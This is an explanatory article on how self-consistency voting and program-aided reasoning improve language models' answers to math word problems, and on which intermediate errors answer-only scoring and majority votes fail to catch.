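# Self-consistency voting and program-aided reasoning: how they work and which intermediate errors they miss

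## Chains of thought, final answers and intermediate errors

Self-consistency and program-aided reasoning, both introduced in 2022, are two methods for making a large language model's answers to numerical questions more accurate. Self-consistency has the model work through the same question many times and takes the most common final answer. In program-aided reasoning, the model writes a short computer program, which ordinary software runs to get the answer. Both methods raised scores on mathematical word problems, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) still teach them in their graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. In their basic form, however, neither method checks the intermediate steps after producing a final answer, so a model can misread the question or skip a step, still arrive at the right number, and the error will go undetected.

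Knowing how a model writes out a solution and how researchers decide whether it is right makes it easier to see which errors the two methods deal with.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A decoding rule then picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) write the probability of the k-th token, given the prompt, the question and every token already written, as P(t_k | prompt, question, t_1, …, t_{k−1}). If the model writes a wrong number, that number therefore becomes part of the input for every later token.

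The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Suppose a model has written "16 − 3 − 4 =" and gives the token 9 a probability of 60%, 8 a probability of 30% and 7 a probability of 10%. Greedy decoding writes 9 every time the question is repeated. If 8 had the highest probability, greedy decoding would make the same mistake every time. The rule also considers only the next token, and the most probable one can begin a line of working that is worse overall than one with a less probable start.

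Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so in the same example the model would write 8 in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% become roughly 78, 20 and 2%, and at T = 2 they become 47, 33 and 19%. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

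Researchers choose the temperature to suit the purpose. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a temperature of 0 to generate one solution per problem and 0.7 to generate a hundred, because a hundred nearly identical solutions would be of little use. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. For three of their four models, they also sampled each token from only the 40 most probable, to exclude very unlikely ones.

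### Worked examples with written steps

Before 2022, the usual way to have a model solve a word problem without retraining it was to show it a few solved examples first. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each, and the solution says only that the answer is 11. A model that follows this pattern has to give its own answer almost immediately, without writing out the intermediate steps.

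In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added worked steps to the example answers without changing the model. Their Roger example shows the steps before the answer: Roger starts with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. A sufficiently large model follows this format and writes out steps for the new question too, which are called the chain of thought, or chain for short. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for all but one of their word-problem tests. Eight examples raised the share of problems that Google's PaLM 540B model solved on one well-known test from 17.9% to 56.9%. A prompt that asked for a row of dots instead of steps brought no such gain, so the content of the steps seemed to matter, not only the extra computation. A later variant, which van Duijn and colleagues also describe,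 drops the examples and adds the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the question.

A chain splits one hard prediction into several easier ones. Once the model has written that 9 eggs remain, it only needs to multiply 9 by 2. But because each step depends on earlier text, an early error can carry through to the final answer. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question that takes 50 additions. If each addition is right 90% of the time, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that the additions fail independently and that no errors cancel out. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) made the same point more generally, writing that such models have no mechanism for correcting their own errors. That is less true of today's reasoning models, which learn in training to write a long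 chain before answering and often go back over earlier steps.

Wei and colleagues saw a chain of thought as a window onto the model's behaviour that gives people a chance to find where a solution went wrong. But they left open how far the written steps match the computation inside the model, and listed among their method's limitations that there is "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths."

### Why benchmarks check only the final answer

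Much of the evidence on self-consistency and program-aided reasoning comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems published by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. The problems were written by people and take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. The set includes worked solutions, but the standard measure, final-answer accuracy, is based only on the final answer. It is the share of questions on which the model's last number equals the reference number.

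A few lines of code can do this scoring. For arithmetic questions, Wang and colleagues take the first number after the words "The answer is" and discard the rest of the chain. At two minutes per chain, one person would need about 44 hours to read one chain for each of the 1,319 test questions, and 40 times as long for a method that samples 40 chains per question. Comparing the steps with the reference solution by computer is also difficult, because a problem usually has several valid solutions. If one chain subtracts 3 and then 4 from 16, while another adds 3 and 4 first and subtracts 7, a text comparison would mark one of them wrong.

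A score based only on the final answer cannot separate a sound solution from a lucky one. Wei and colleagues print a chain about 36 penguins, a third of which go swimming while another third go into a cave. The question asks how many remain outside. The chain works out that 12 penguins swim and 12 enter the cave, then gives 12 as the answer without subtracting. The answer is correct because the three groups happen to be the same size. Wei and colleagues add that such accidents are less likely when a model has to produce a number than when it picks from a few options or says yes or no. This is a fair defence of GSM8K as a test, but it covers only errors that lead to an arbitrary number. Other errors leave the answer unchanged mainly for a structural reason rather than by luck.

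Researchers have also used answer-only labels in training. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to judge solutions, and labelled each training solution correct or incorrect solely by its final answer. They acknowledged that some solutions labelled correct would contain flawed reasoning.

### One problem, four chains

The running example is a GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3 for breakfast, bakes muffins with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she earn a day? The answer is $18. The table gives four short chains of thought for this problem, written as illustrations rather than copied from a model's output.

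| Chain | Final answer | Intermediate error | Answer-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She eats 3 and bakes with 4. 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs remain. 9 × 2 = 18. | $18 | None | Right |
| She eats 3 and bakes with 4. 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 eggs remain. 8 × 2 = 16. | $16 | Calculation error | Wrong |
| She eats 3 and bakes with 4. 16 − 3 = 13 eggs remain. 13 × 2 = 26. | $26 | Logic error | Wrong |
| She eats 4 and bakes with 3. 16 − 4 − 3 = 9 eggs remain. 9 × 2 = 18. | $18 | Value grounding error | Right |

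An intermediate error is a wrong or unjustified step before the final answer, whether or not the answer is right. Three of the four chains contain such an error, but scoring only the final answers detects two of the three.

The $16 chain contains a calculation error, since the expression is right but the result is wrong. Wei and colleagues call this a calculator error, because running the expression through a calculator would fix the whole chain. In one of their examples, a model multiplies 3 rose bushes by 25 roses by 8 thorns and gets 300 instead of 600. Calculation errors often make the final answer wrong, but not always. *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a paper on generating problems that mix logic with arithmetic, includes a case in which a model gets 26,047 instead of 25,913. A later step takes the smaller of two quantities, one computed from this number and the other equal to −69. The first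 quantity is in the millions either way, so the result is −69 and the final answer is correct.

The $26 chain contains a logic error. It reads every value correctly but combines them by the wrong procedure, without subtracting the eggs for baking. In the slides for their paper, Wang and colleagues show a different logic error on the same problem. That chain adds 3 and 4 to get the 7 eggs that Janet uses, then calculates the revenue from those 7 eggs, $14, instead of from the other 9. A calculator would not fix either chain, since all the arithmetic is correct.

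In the last chain, the model swaps the number of eggs Janet eats for breakfast with the number she bakes with. Chen and colleagues call this a value grounding error, meaning that a model assigns the wrong value to a quantity in the question. Their solution to the duck problem names each quantity, setting eaten_eggs to 3 and baked_eggs to 4, which makes a swap easy to spot. The swap doesn't change the answer because both numbers are subtracted. But it would matter if someone reused the chain. For example, a model that used those values to calculate how many eggs Janet bakes with in a week would get 21 instead of 28.

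A real chain can contain more than one kind of error. Wei and colleagues give an example about Jill, who works 50 weeks a year as a teacher and cheerleading coach. To find her annual coaching hours, the model multiplies 15 hours a week by her hourly pay of $30 instead of by 50 weeks, which is a value grounding error. It then makes a calculation error, adding up her salary as $36,500 when its own figures come to $48,500. The correct salary is $57,500.

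Other papers classify errors differently. *Parrot* (2025), which covers training on both written chains and programs, sorts the main errors in written chains into comprehension errors, calculation errors and logic inconsistencies. For programs, its main categories are reasoning errors and errors in defining variables. One of its comprehension errors concerns a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The model doubles the 2 instead of halving it and answers 6, where the correct total is 3. This mistake could be classed as a misread value or a wrong procedure. Treating it as a logic error seems more consistent, because the question never states the amount of white fibre and the model has to work it out. Careful readers could still disagree, and any count of error types depends to some extent on such decisions.

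### Preventing, outvoting and correcting an error

One way to improve final answers is to prevent errors, so that the wrong step never appears. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) does this for arithmetic by having a Python interpreter carry out the calculation. The $16 chain then cannot occur in that form, because the interpreter computes 16 − 3 − 4 as 9. The $26 chain still can, because the interpreter has no access to the question. A program that subtracts only the breakfast eggs will run without error and return 26.

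A method may also outvote an error, leaving the wrong step uncorrected while chains with a different final answer outnumber the one that contains it. If the four duck chains were samples from one model, self-consistency would return $18, with two votes against one each for $16 and $26. The vote would not identify the errors in the two losing chains, and it would give the chain with the swapped values, which also reached $18, as much weight as the sound one. If most of the samples had omitted the baking, self-consistency would have returned $26.

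Finding and correcting an error takes more work, because a person, a program or another model has to go through the chain, identify the wrong step and replace it. The difficulty depends on the type of error. Anyone can find the slip in the $16 chain by redoing the subtraction, without knowing what the numbers stand for. To find the error in the $26 chain, the checker has to reread the question and see that the eggs in the muffins are not for sale. To find the swapped values, the checker has to compare each number with the phrase it came from. Neither the arithmetic nor the final answer in that chain looks wrong, so a procedure that examines only chains with doubtful-looking answers would miss it.

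## Self-consistency: the 2022 method and the arithmetic of the vote

The duck problem has one right answer but several ways to reach it. Wang and colleagues built self-consistency on this observation. They hypothesised that chains with correct reasoning agree on their final answer more often than faulty chains, because errors tend to lead to different numbers. If so, a program can find the right answer by counting final answers, without anyone reading the chains.

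### Sampling chains and counting answers

Self-consistency uses the same prompt as an ordinary chain of thought, but the user samples many chains, typically 40, instead of taking one by greedy decoding. The model writes each chain without access to the others. A short program cuts off each output where the model starts a new question of its own, extracts the final answer and counts how often each answer occurs. It returns the most frequent answer or, in a tie, the one that came up first. Unlike the approach of Cobbe and colleagues, who trained a verifier, the method needs no further training and no second model.

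If the m chains end in the answers a_1, …, a_m, the rule is:

answer returned = argmax over a of Σ 1(a_j = a), summed over j = 1, …, m

The term 1(a_j = a) equals 1 if chain j ends in the answer a, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. Argmax selects the answer with the most votes. The formula does not include the steps of the chains.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Google's 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA. Greedy decoding gave $14 for the duck problem, which is wrong. Of five sampled chains, three ended in $18, one in $26 and one in $14, so the vote chose the right answer, $18. The $26 chain set up 16 − 4 − 3 correctly but calculated it as 13. One of the three $18 chains falsely states that Janet eats 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, although four of those eggs go into muffins for her friends. Wang and colleagues mark this chain as correct, which is arguably fair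 because the error doesn't affect the calculation.

A larger vote, made up for illustration, shows what the count keeps and what it throws away.

| Number of chains | What each chain does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Subtracts 3 and 4 from 16, then multiplies 9 by 2 | $18 |
| 1 | Swaps the eggs eaten and the eggs baked, then calculates correctly | $18 |
| 1 | Writes 16 − 3 = 12 and 12 − 4 = 9, two slips that cancel out | $18 |
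| 2 | Leaves out the muffins and multiplies 13 by 2 | $26 |
| 1 | Sets up 16 − 3 − 4 but works it out as 13 | $26 |
| 1 | Leaves out the breakfast and multiplies 12 by 2 | $24 |

The vote is six for $18, three for $26 and one for $24. Self-consistency returns $18, and the agreement, the share of chains that give the winning answer, is 60%. Two of the six chains for $18 are faulty, but the tally would be the same if all six were sound or if none were. If an application showed its user one of the six at random to explain the answer, it would show a faulty chain one time in three.

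The program never corrects a step, so the losing chains keep their errors too. If three of the four sound chains had also left out the muffins, $26 would have won by six votes to three, and the same rule would have discarded the one remaining sound chain.

### Which answers count as the same

The rule combines votes only when a program can recognise the answers as equal. For arithmetic, this mostly means putting numbers in a standard format. Without this step, the six chains in the table that reach $18 might split into two votes each for "18", "$18" and "18.00", and $26 would win with three. For the commonsense tests, which ask for an option or for yes or no, Wang and colleagues compare the full text after "The answer is". They restrict the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but suggest that it could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two answers agree.

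Code and proofs are harder to match. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) point out in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that two programs can implement the same algorithm with different variable names and helper functions, so an exact comparison would split their votes. Their method instead has the model write a single answer, choosing each token by how probable it is after several different chains. It did best on their code-generation tests, but in mathematics it only came close to a plain vote, which they call a particularly strong baseline there.

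Votes can also be hard to count when the answers are mathematical expressions. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used a large set of stored chains for GSM8K and for MATH, a collection of competition problems. They could count votes on GSM8K, but they report no vote for MATH because their program for extracting numbers could not parse the expressions used as answers.

### Adding up the chains behind an answer

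Wang and colleagues describe the vote as "marginalizing out" the chain. A model does not assign a probability to the answer $18 directly. It assigns one to each complete output, meaning a chain r together with its final answer a. The probability of the answer alone is the sum over every chain that could lead to it:

P(a | question) = Σ P(r, a | question), summed over all chains r

The term "marginalize" comes from probability tables, where row totals are written in the margin. Summing over the reasoning chains in the same way gives each answer a single probability that no longer refers to individual chains.

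Voting can beat a single chain because a right answer that the model can reach in many ways may have more total probability than a wrong answer with one very probable chain. Suppose the most probable chain for the duck problem has a probability of 20% and ends in $14, while five other chains with a probability of 10% each end in $18. Choosing the most probable chain gives $14, but adding up the probabilities for each answer gives $18, by 50% to 20%. The same can happen with real chains, although their probabilities are far smaller because each consists of dozens of tokens.

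There are too many possible chains to list, so self-consistency estimates the sum by sampling. If the model has a 60% probability of ending in $18, about 60% of a large sample of chains will end in $18. The sum includes both sound and faulty chains. In the ten-chain vote, sound chains contribute 40 percentage points to the share of $18 and faulty ones contribute 20, but the count records only the total of 60. Somebody would have to read the chains to estimate the 40 separately.

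Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, divide the error of such an estimate into two parts. Let p be the probability with which the model gives a certain answer, n the number of chains, and c equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected squared difference between the share of votes and c is

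p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

The first part is the estimation error, which comes from sampling a limited number of chains. For a right answer with p = 0.6, it is 0.024 with 10 chains and 0.006 with 40. The second part, the model error, is 0.16 regardless of the number of chains. More sampling therefore gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer but doesn't change that tendency.

### When more votes help and when they hurt

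The effect on accuracy is easiest to calculate for a question with two possible answers. Suppose each chain has a 0.6 probability of being right and the user samples three. The vote is right if all three chains are right (probability 0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The total is 0.648, an improvement on 0.6. If each chain's probability of being right is only 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the vote does worse than a single chain.

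This is Condorcet's jury theorem. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves it by adding two votes at a time. The new votes can change the result only if the majority led by one vote before. When one vote becomes three, two right votes overturn a wrong first vote with probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144, and two wrong votes overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.648. Each further pair adds a little more, and accuracy reaches about 90% with 41 votes. If each vote is right with probability 0.4 instead, accuracy falls to about 10% with 41 votes.

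Most questions in GSM8K have a number as their answer, so the wrong votes can be split among many different numbers. The right answer can therefore win without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other answer. Suppose each chain has a 30% chance of reaching the right answer and a 10% chance of reaching each of seven wrong ones. A single chain is wrong 70% of the time, but in a vote among 40 chains, the right answer gets 12 votes on average and each wrong answer gets 4.

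Suppose instead that one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the right answer still has 30%, and the rest is spread over many rare answers. The vote now favors the wrong answer. The table gives approximate chances that the right answer wins, assuming independently sampled chains.

| Chains sampled | Seven wrong answers at 10% each | One wrong answer at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 40 | More than 90% | About 20% |
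| 100 | More than 99% | About 10% |
| 400 | Practically 100% | Less than 1% |

The law of large numbers explains both columns. As the number of chains grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the model, so the most probable answer ends up with the most votes. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this to prove that the chance of a correct vote goes to 0 if some wrong answer is more probable than the right one. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) shows that the same limits hold for people choosing independently among several options. If several options tie for the highest probability, each is equally likely to win.

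The 40 chains are independent only in that the software draws each one separately. They all come from the same model and prompt, so if the wording of a question leads the model to the wrong procedure in 40% of its chains, every new chain carries the same 40% risk. Sampling more chains gives a more reliable estimate of the model's most probable answer, but it cannot correct that answer if it is wrong.

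Bay and Yearick analysed 10,000 stored chains per GSM8K problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. A single chain was right 77% of the time. The vote levelled off at 87%, although almost every problem had at least one chain with the right answer. So for about an eighth of the problems, the model could produce the right answer but produced a particular wrong answer more often.

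They also show how much the method depends on errors being scattered. On 500 problems from MATH, an even smaller Llama model gave the right answer in more than half of its chains for only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, where its wrong answers varied enough that the right answer was still the most common.

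Voting can also replace a single chain's correct answer with a wrong one. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares the first of five samples with a vote among all five on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. For a 7B model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, voting corrected 98 wrong answers but made 58 correct answers wrong. For GPT-5, it corrected 18 and made no correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. On the questions that the strongest models missed, all five samples usually gave the same wrong answer, so voting could not correct it.

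### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four language models: UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B and PaLM-540B from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-3 in two versions. For each question they sampled 40 chains, took the vote and compared the result with one chain from greedy decoding. Because sampling is random, they repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the scores. For the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K alone, they sampled more than half a million chains per model and scored only the final answers.

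| Model | Test | Greedy decoding | Vote among 40 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| LaMDA-137B | GSM8K | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | GSM8K | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| UL2-20B | GSM8K | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| PaLM-540B | MultiArith (arithmetic) | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| PaLM-540B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| PaLM-540B | CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% |

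The gain of 17.9 points for PaLM on GSM8K was remarkable for a method that leaves the model unchanged. Voting helped almost as much with two other sets of example solutions that Wang and colleagues wrote, raising PaLM's accuracy from 54.6% to 72.1% and from 54.0% to 70.4%. Other gains were smaller. PaLM already solved nearly all of MultiArith, so it had little room to improve, and UL2 solved so few problems that its correct answers rarely had the most votes. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, wrong votes are split among only a few options, which may be one reason the gain was less than two points.

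The length of the chains matters too. When Wang and colleagues replaced the sentences in LaMDA's example solutions with bare equations, greedy decoding solved only 5.0% of GSM8K, and voting among 40 chains solved 6.5%. They attributed the small gain to the shortness of the equations, which leaves the model little room to vary its solution.

Most of the benefit comes from the first chains, so Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10. LaMDA's score on GSM8K rose from 17.1% with greedy decoding to 21.1% with a vote among 5 chains, 24.3% with 10 and 27.7% with 40. On these figures 10 looks like the better choice, since it gave about two thirds of the 40-chain gain with a quarter of the sampling, while 5 gave less than 40% of it.

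The computation needed to generate text grows in proportion to the number of chains. In 2022, Wang and colleagues ran PaLM on 192 of Google's specialised TPU chips, and most jobs of about a thousand questions took between 2 and 12 hours. Zhou and colleagues later reduced the number of chains by adding the model's own probabilities to the vote and dropping very improbable chains. On four sets of mathematical problems, they matched the accuracy of self-consistency with half the samples or fewer. This speeds up the vote, but a wrong answer that many chains reach can still win.

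Sampling extra chains improves accuracy less when the model is stronger. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. A single chain scored 98%, and 15 chains scored 99.6% but used about 15 times as many tokens. Loo regards this as wasteful. However, the extra chains eliminated four out of five errors, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. The study is small, and it tests a variant of the 2022 method in which a second model picks the most consistent answer instead of a program counting votes.

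### Weighting, ranking and beam search

A plain count gives every chain one vote, even though the model assigns some chains a higher probability than others. Weighting each vote by the probability of its chain would use this information, but it would also favor short chains, because a chain's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and therefore shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a chain of 30 tokens has a probability of about 4% and a chain of 60 tokens about 0.2%. The shorter chain would count more than 20 times as much, regardless of its quality.

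Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability of its chain, with and without a correction for length. On GSM8K with PaLM, adding up the uncorrected weights for each answer gave 59.9% accuracy, the corrected weights 74.1% and the plain count 74.4%. The corrected weights made almost no difference because PaLM assigned its chains similar probabilities per token. Wang and colleagues infer that the model could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. This is discouraging for finding faulty steps, because a weighted vote could have reduced the influence of faulty chains without extra computation if the model had given them lower probabilities.

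Sample-and-rank has the same weakness. It samples many chains but returns the answer of the single most probable one, with probability again corrected for length. On GPT-3, it improved on greedy decoding by much less than voting did with the same number of chains.

Beam search produces several chains without random sampling. At each token it keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial chains, called beams, and drops the rest. Wang and colleagues tried it with UL2 on AQuA, a multiple-choice test of algebra problems. The most probable of 40 beams was right on 10.2% of the questions, a vote among the 40 beams on 24.2%, and a vote among 40 sampled chains on 26.9%. Guessing among the five options would score 20%, so these figures alone are weak evidence. On MultiArith, where the model has to produce a number, voting also worked better with sampled chains (14.7%) than with beams (10.8%),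 probably because beams tend to be near copies of one another and so repeat the same errors.

Sampling different chains from one prompt improves the vote more than varying the prompt does. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains sampled from one prompt. A vote over 40 greedy answers scored far lower, at 58.9% when each prompt used a different set of examples and 59.6% when each used the same examples in a different order. A vote between one greedy answer from PaLM and one from LaMDA did even worse, at 36.9%. With only two answers, every disagreement is a tie, so the result lies close to the average of the two models' own scores.

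### Scrambled examples and wrong populations

Two of the results directly concern intermediate steps. In the first, Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the steps of the prompt's worked examples with random ones but left the final answers unchanged. One example asks about a car park with 3 cars, where 2 more arrive. Its altered steps contradicted the question by starting with 7 cars and adding 6, and they ended with the false equation 7 + 6 = 5.

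Scrambling the examples in the prompt lowered LaMDA's GSM8K score with greedy decoding only from 17.1% to 14.9%. With a vote among 40 chains, the score with scrambled examples rose to 23.4%, well above that of a single chain with intact examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-consistency makes a model more robust to mistakes in the prompt. But the fairer comparison is with a vote under intact examples, which scored 27.7%. Scrambling therefore lowered the score by 4.3 points with voting, compared with 2.2 points without it.

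The small loss suggests that the model copied the form of a worked solution from the examples and relied little on the sums being correct. This fits the earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which rows of dots did not help, because scrambling the numbers leaves the sentences and the order of the steps intact. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in training in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. When they trained a 32B model on long written solutions, replacing 70% of the digits in them with random ones lowered its average score only from 66.3% to 62.0%. Replacing all the digits lowered it to 2.7%. Shuffling all the steps while keeping the numbers lowered it to 56.1%, slightly below the 56.7% the model scored before this training.

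The correct final answers may also have helped LaMDA. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished chains with correct steps and a wrong stated answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly repeated the stated answer, while a 32B model almost never did. Garcia's chains addressed the question being asked, whereas LaMDA's examples addressed other questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

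After reading the scrambled examples, LaMDA may have written sound solutions anyway, or it may have copied their errors and written false equations above correct answers. Wang and colleagues scored only the final answers, and the 23.4% result is compatible with either possibility.

The second result is a single question from StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. It asks whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. With greedy decoding, the model answered yes without supporting facts. In one sampled chain, it stated that Albany, New York is larger and answered no. In another, it also answered no, giving populations of about 88,000 for the Georgia city and about 95,000 for the New York one. No is the correct answer, but Wang and colleagues note that the two population figures are incorrect.

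The conclusion depends only on which figure is larger. If New York's is larger, a chain reaches the correct answer, "no", even when its figures are wrong by thousands. Voting corrected the answer from greedy decoding here, but it left the population figures unchecked. A reader who took Albany's population from a chain that reached the majority answer would get a wrong number.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that language models "sometimes generate incorrect or nonsensical reasoning paths" and call for further work to ground what the models write. They also suggest that self-consistency could be used to collect useful written explanations from a model, by keeping the chains that agree with the winning answer. The Albany chain and the two faulty duck chains would pass that filter, so anyone collecting explanations this way would need to check the steps separately.

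### Agreement as a sign of uncertainty

The vote also shows the level of agreement, meaning the share of chains that gave the winning answer, without further sampling. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on questions with higher agreement. They suggest treating low agreement as a sign that the model's confidence is low. An application might accept an answer backed by 38 of 40 chains and send one backed by only 12 to a person.

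The level of agreement among chains helps identify doubtful answers, as long as the model's errors differ from chain to chain. If 90% of the chains misread a question in the same way, the agreement is 90% and the answer is wrong. Shared errors are a greater concern on hard questions, where agreement is less reliable than on GSM8K.

High agreement is not evidence of sound steps either. In the ten-chain vote on the duck problem, six chains agreed on $18, but two of them reached it through faulty steps (the swapped values and the cancelling slips). Without those two, four of the remaining eight chains would have agreed, or 50%. Including them raised the agreement to 60% and made the answer look more certain.

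## Voting on hard questions: experiments with recent models

The models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2022 wrote a few lines of working before answering, whereas reasoning models write thousands of tokens. Until recently, nobody had isolated how the longer reasoning affects voting. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same model and compared the wrong answers. With reasoning on, the model made fewer errors, but its errors were more often identical, and voting cannot remove identical errors.

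### One model with reasoning on and off

Althoubi tested Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, because a setting turns the long reasoning chain on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one cannot isolate the effect of reasoning on errors, because the two usually differ in training data and size as well. With the setting off, Qwen3 still writes a short solution. Althoubi ran the 8B and 32B versions in both modes and added two Olmo-3-Think models, which reason, and two Gemma 3 models, which do not.

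Each of these eight set-ups answered 1,171 questions eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers. The questions came from MATH-500, two American mathematics competitions for school pupils (AMC and the harder AIME), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with ten options per question.

To measure how far errors coincide, Althoubi uses a collision index. It is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random from the model's samples, are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

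C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all wrong answers a

The denominator counts all pairs of wrong answers, and the numerator counts the pairs that match. Suppose eight chains for the duck problem end in the correct $18 twice, $26 four times, and $24 and $14 once each. Six answers are wrong, so the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4, and $26 wins the vote. If the six wrong chains had ended in six different numbers, the index would be 0 and $18 would win with two votes, even though a single chain would still be right 25% of the time.

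| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If the setting had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. They are not fully independent, because every test used the same two models. Individual comparisons are weaker evidence. In four of the ten, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, and the large increase on AMC is based on very few questions.

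On the mathematics tests, reasoning also reduced the variety of answers. The 8B model gave 339 different answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. On the multiple-choice tests, both modes used all the options, but reasoning concentrated more of the errors on one of them. Some models choose an option more often because of its position in the list, but that bias cannot explain the difference, since both modes used the same weights and were given the same list.

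The choice of questions accounts for little of the effect. It was a more serious concern because the reasoning mode gets only the hardest questions wrong, and these may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that both modes had answered wrongly at least twice. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions, by a median of 0.124.

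### Why the raw gains mislead

If reasoning concentrates errors, voting should help reasoning models less, and results on MATH-500 appear to fit this. Going from one chain to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning set-ups and 3.5 for the other four.

But the reasoning models had much less room to improve. Voting raised Qwen3-8B's score without reasoning from 84.4% to 89.4%, or 5.0 of a possible 15.6 points (32%). With reasoning, the score rose from 94.8% to 96.4%, or 1.6 of a possible 5.2 points (31%). Averaged over the four set-ups in each group, voting achieved 25.0% of the possible gain with reasoning and 24.9% without. The closeness of these averages is partly luck, since the individual figures range from 17% to 32%. On the other four tests, voting achieved more of the possible gain with reasoning (16%) than without (9%).

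Althoubi explains this by a second, opposing effect of reasoning. The outcome of a vote is uncertain mainly on questions where fewer than half of a model's answers are right. Reasoning cut the share of such questions from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.4 for the 8B model on GPQA Diamond to 6.5 for the 32B model on AMC. On questions that a model mostly got right, the vote was wrong in at most 0.2% of cases, so whether the few errors coincide hardly matters there.

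On the doubtful questions, concentrated errors should still make voting less accurate. When some but fewer than half of a model's answers were right, voting picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This fits the explanation, but the models were so accurate that there were few such questions, and the difference could be due to chance. There is good evidence that errors are concentrated, but the effect on voting is still uncertain.

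Qwen3-8B scored higher on MATH-500 with reasoning switched on than with voting, and it used fewer tokens. One reasoning chain scored 94.8% with about 5,250 tokens per question, while a vote among eight short chains scored 89.4% with about 9,600.

### Giving some chains more weight

A vote might recover some of the lost questions if it gave more weight to reliable chains. In 2022, weighting by the probability of the whole chain brought no gain. Althoubi tried six other signals, including the length of the chain, the probability of the answer, the number of hedging words such as "maybe", and the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. A seventh method combined all six. Althoubi compared each method with the plain vote in eight set-ups on five tests, making 280 comparisons in total.

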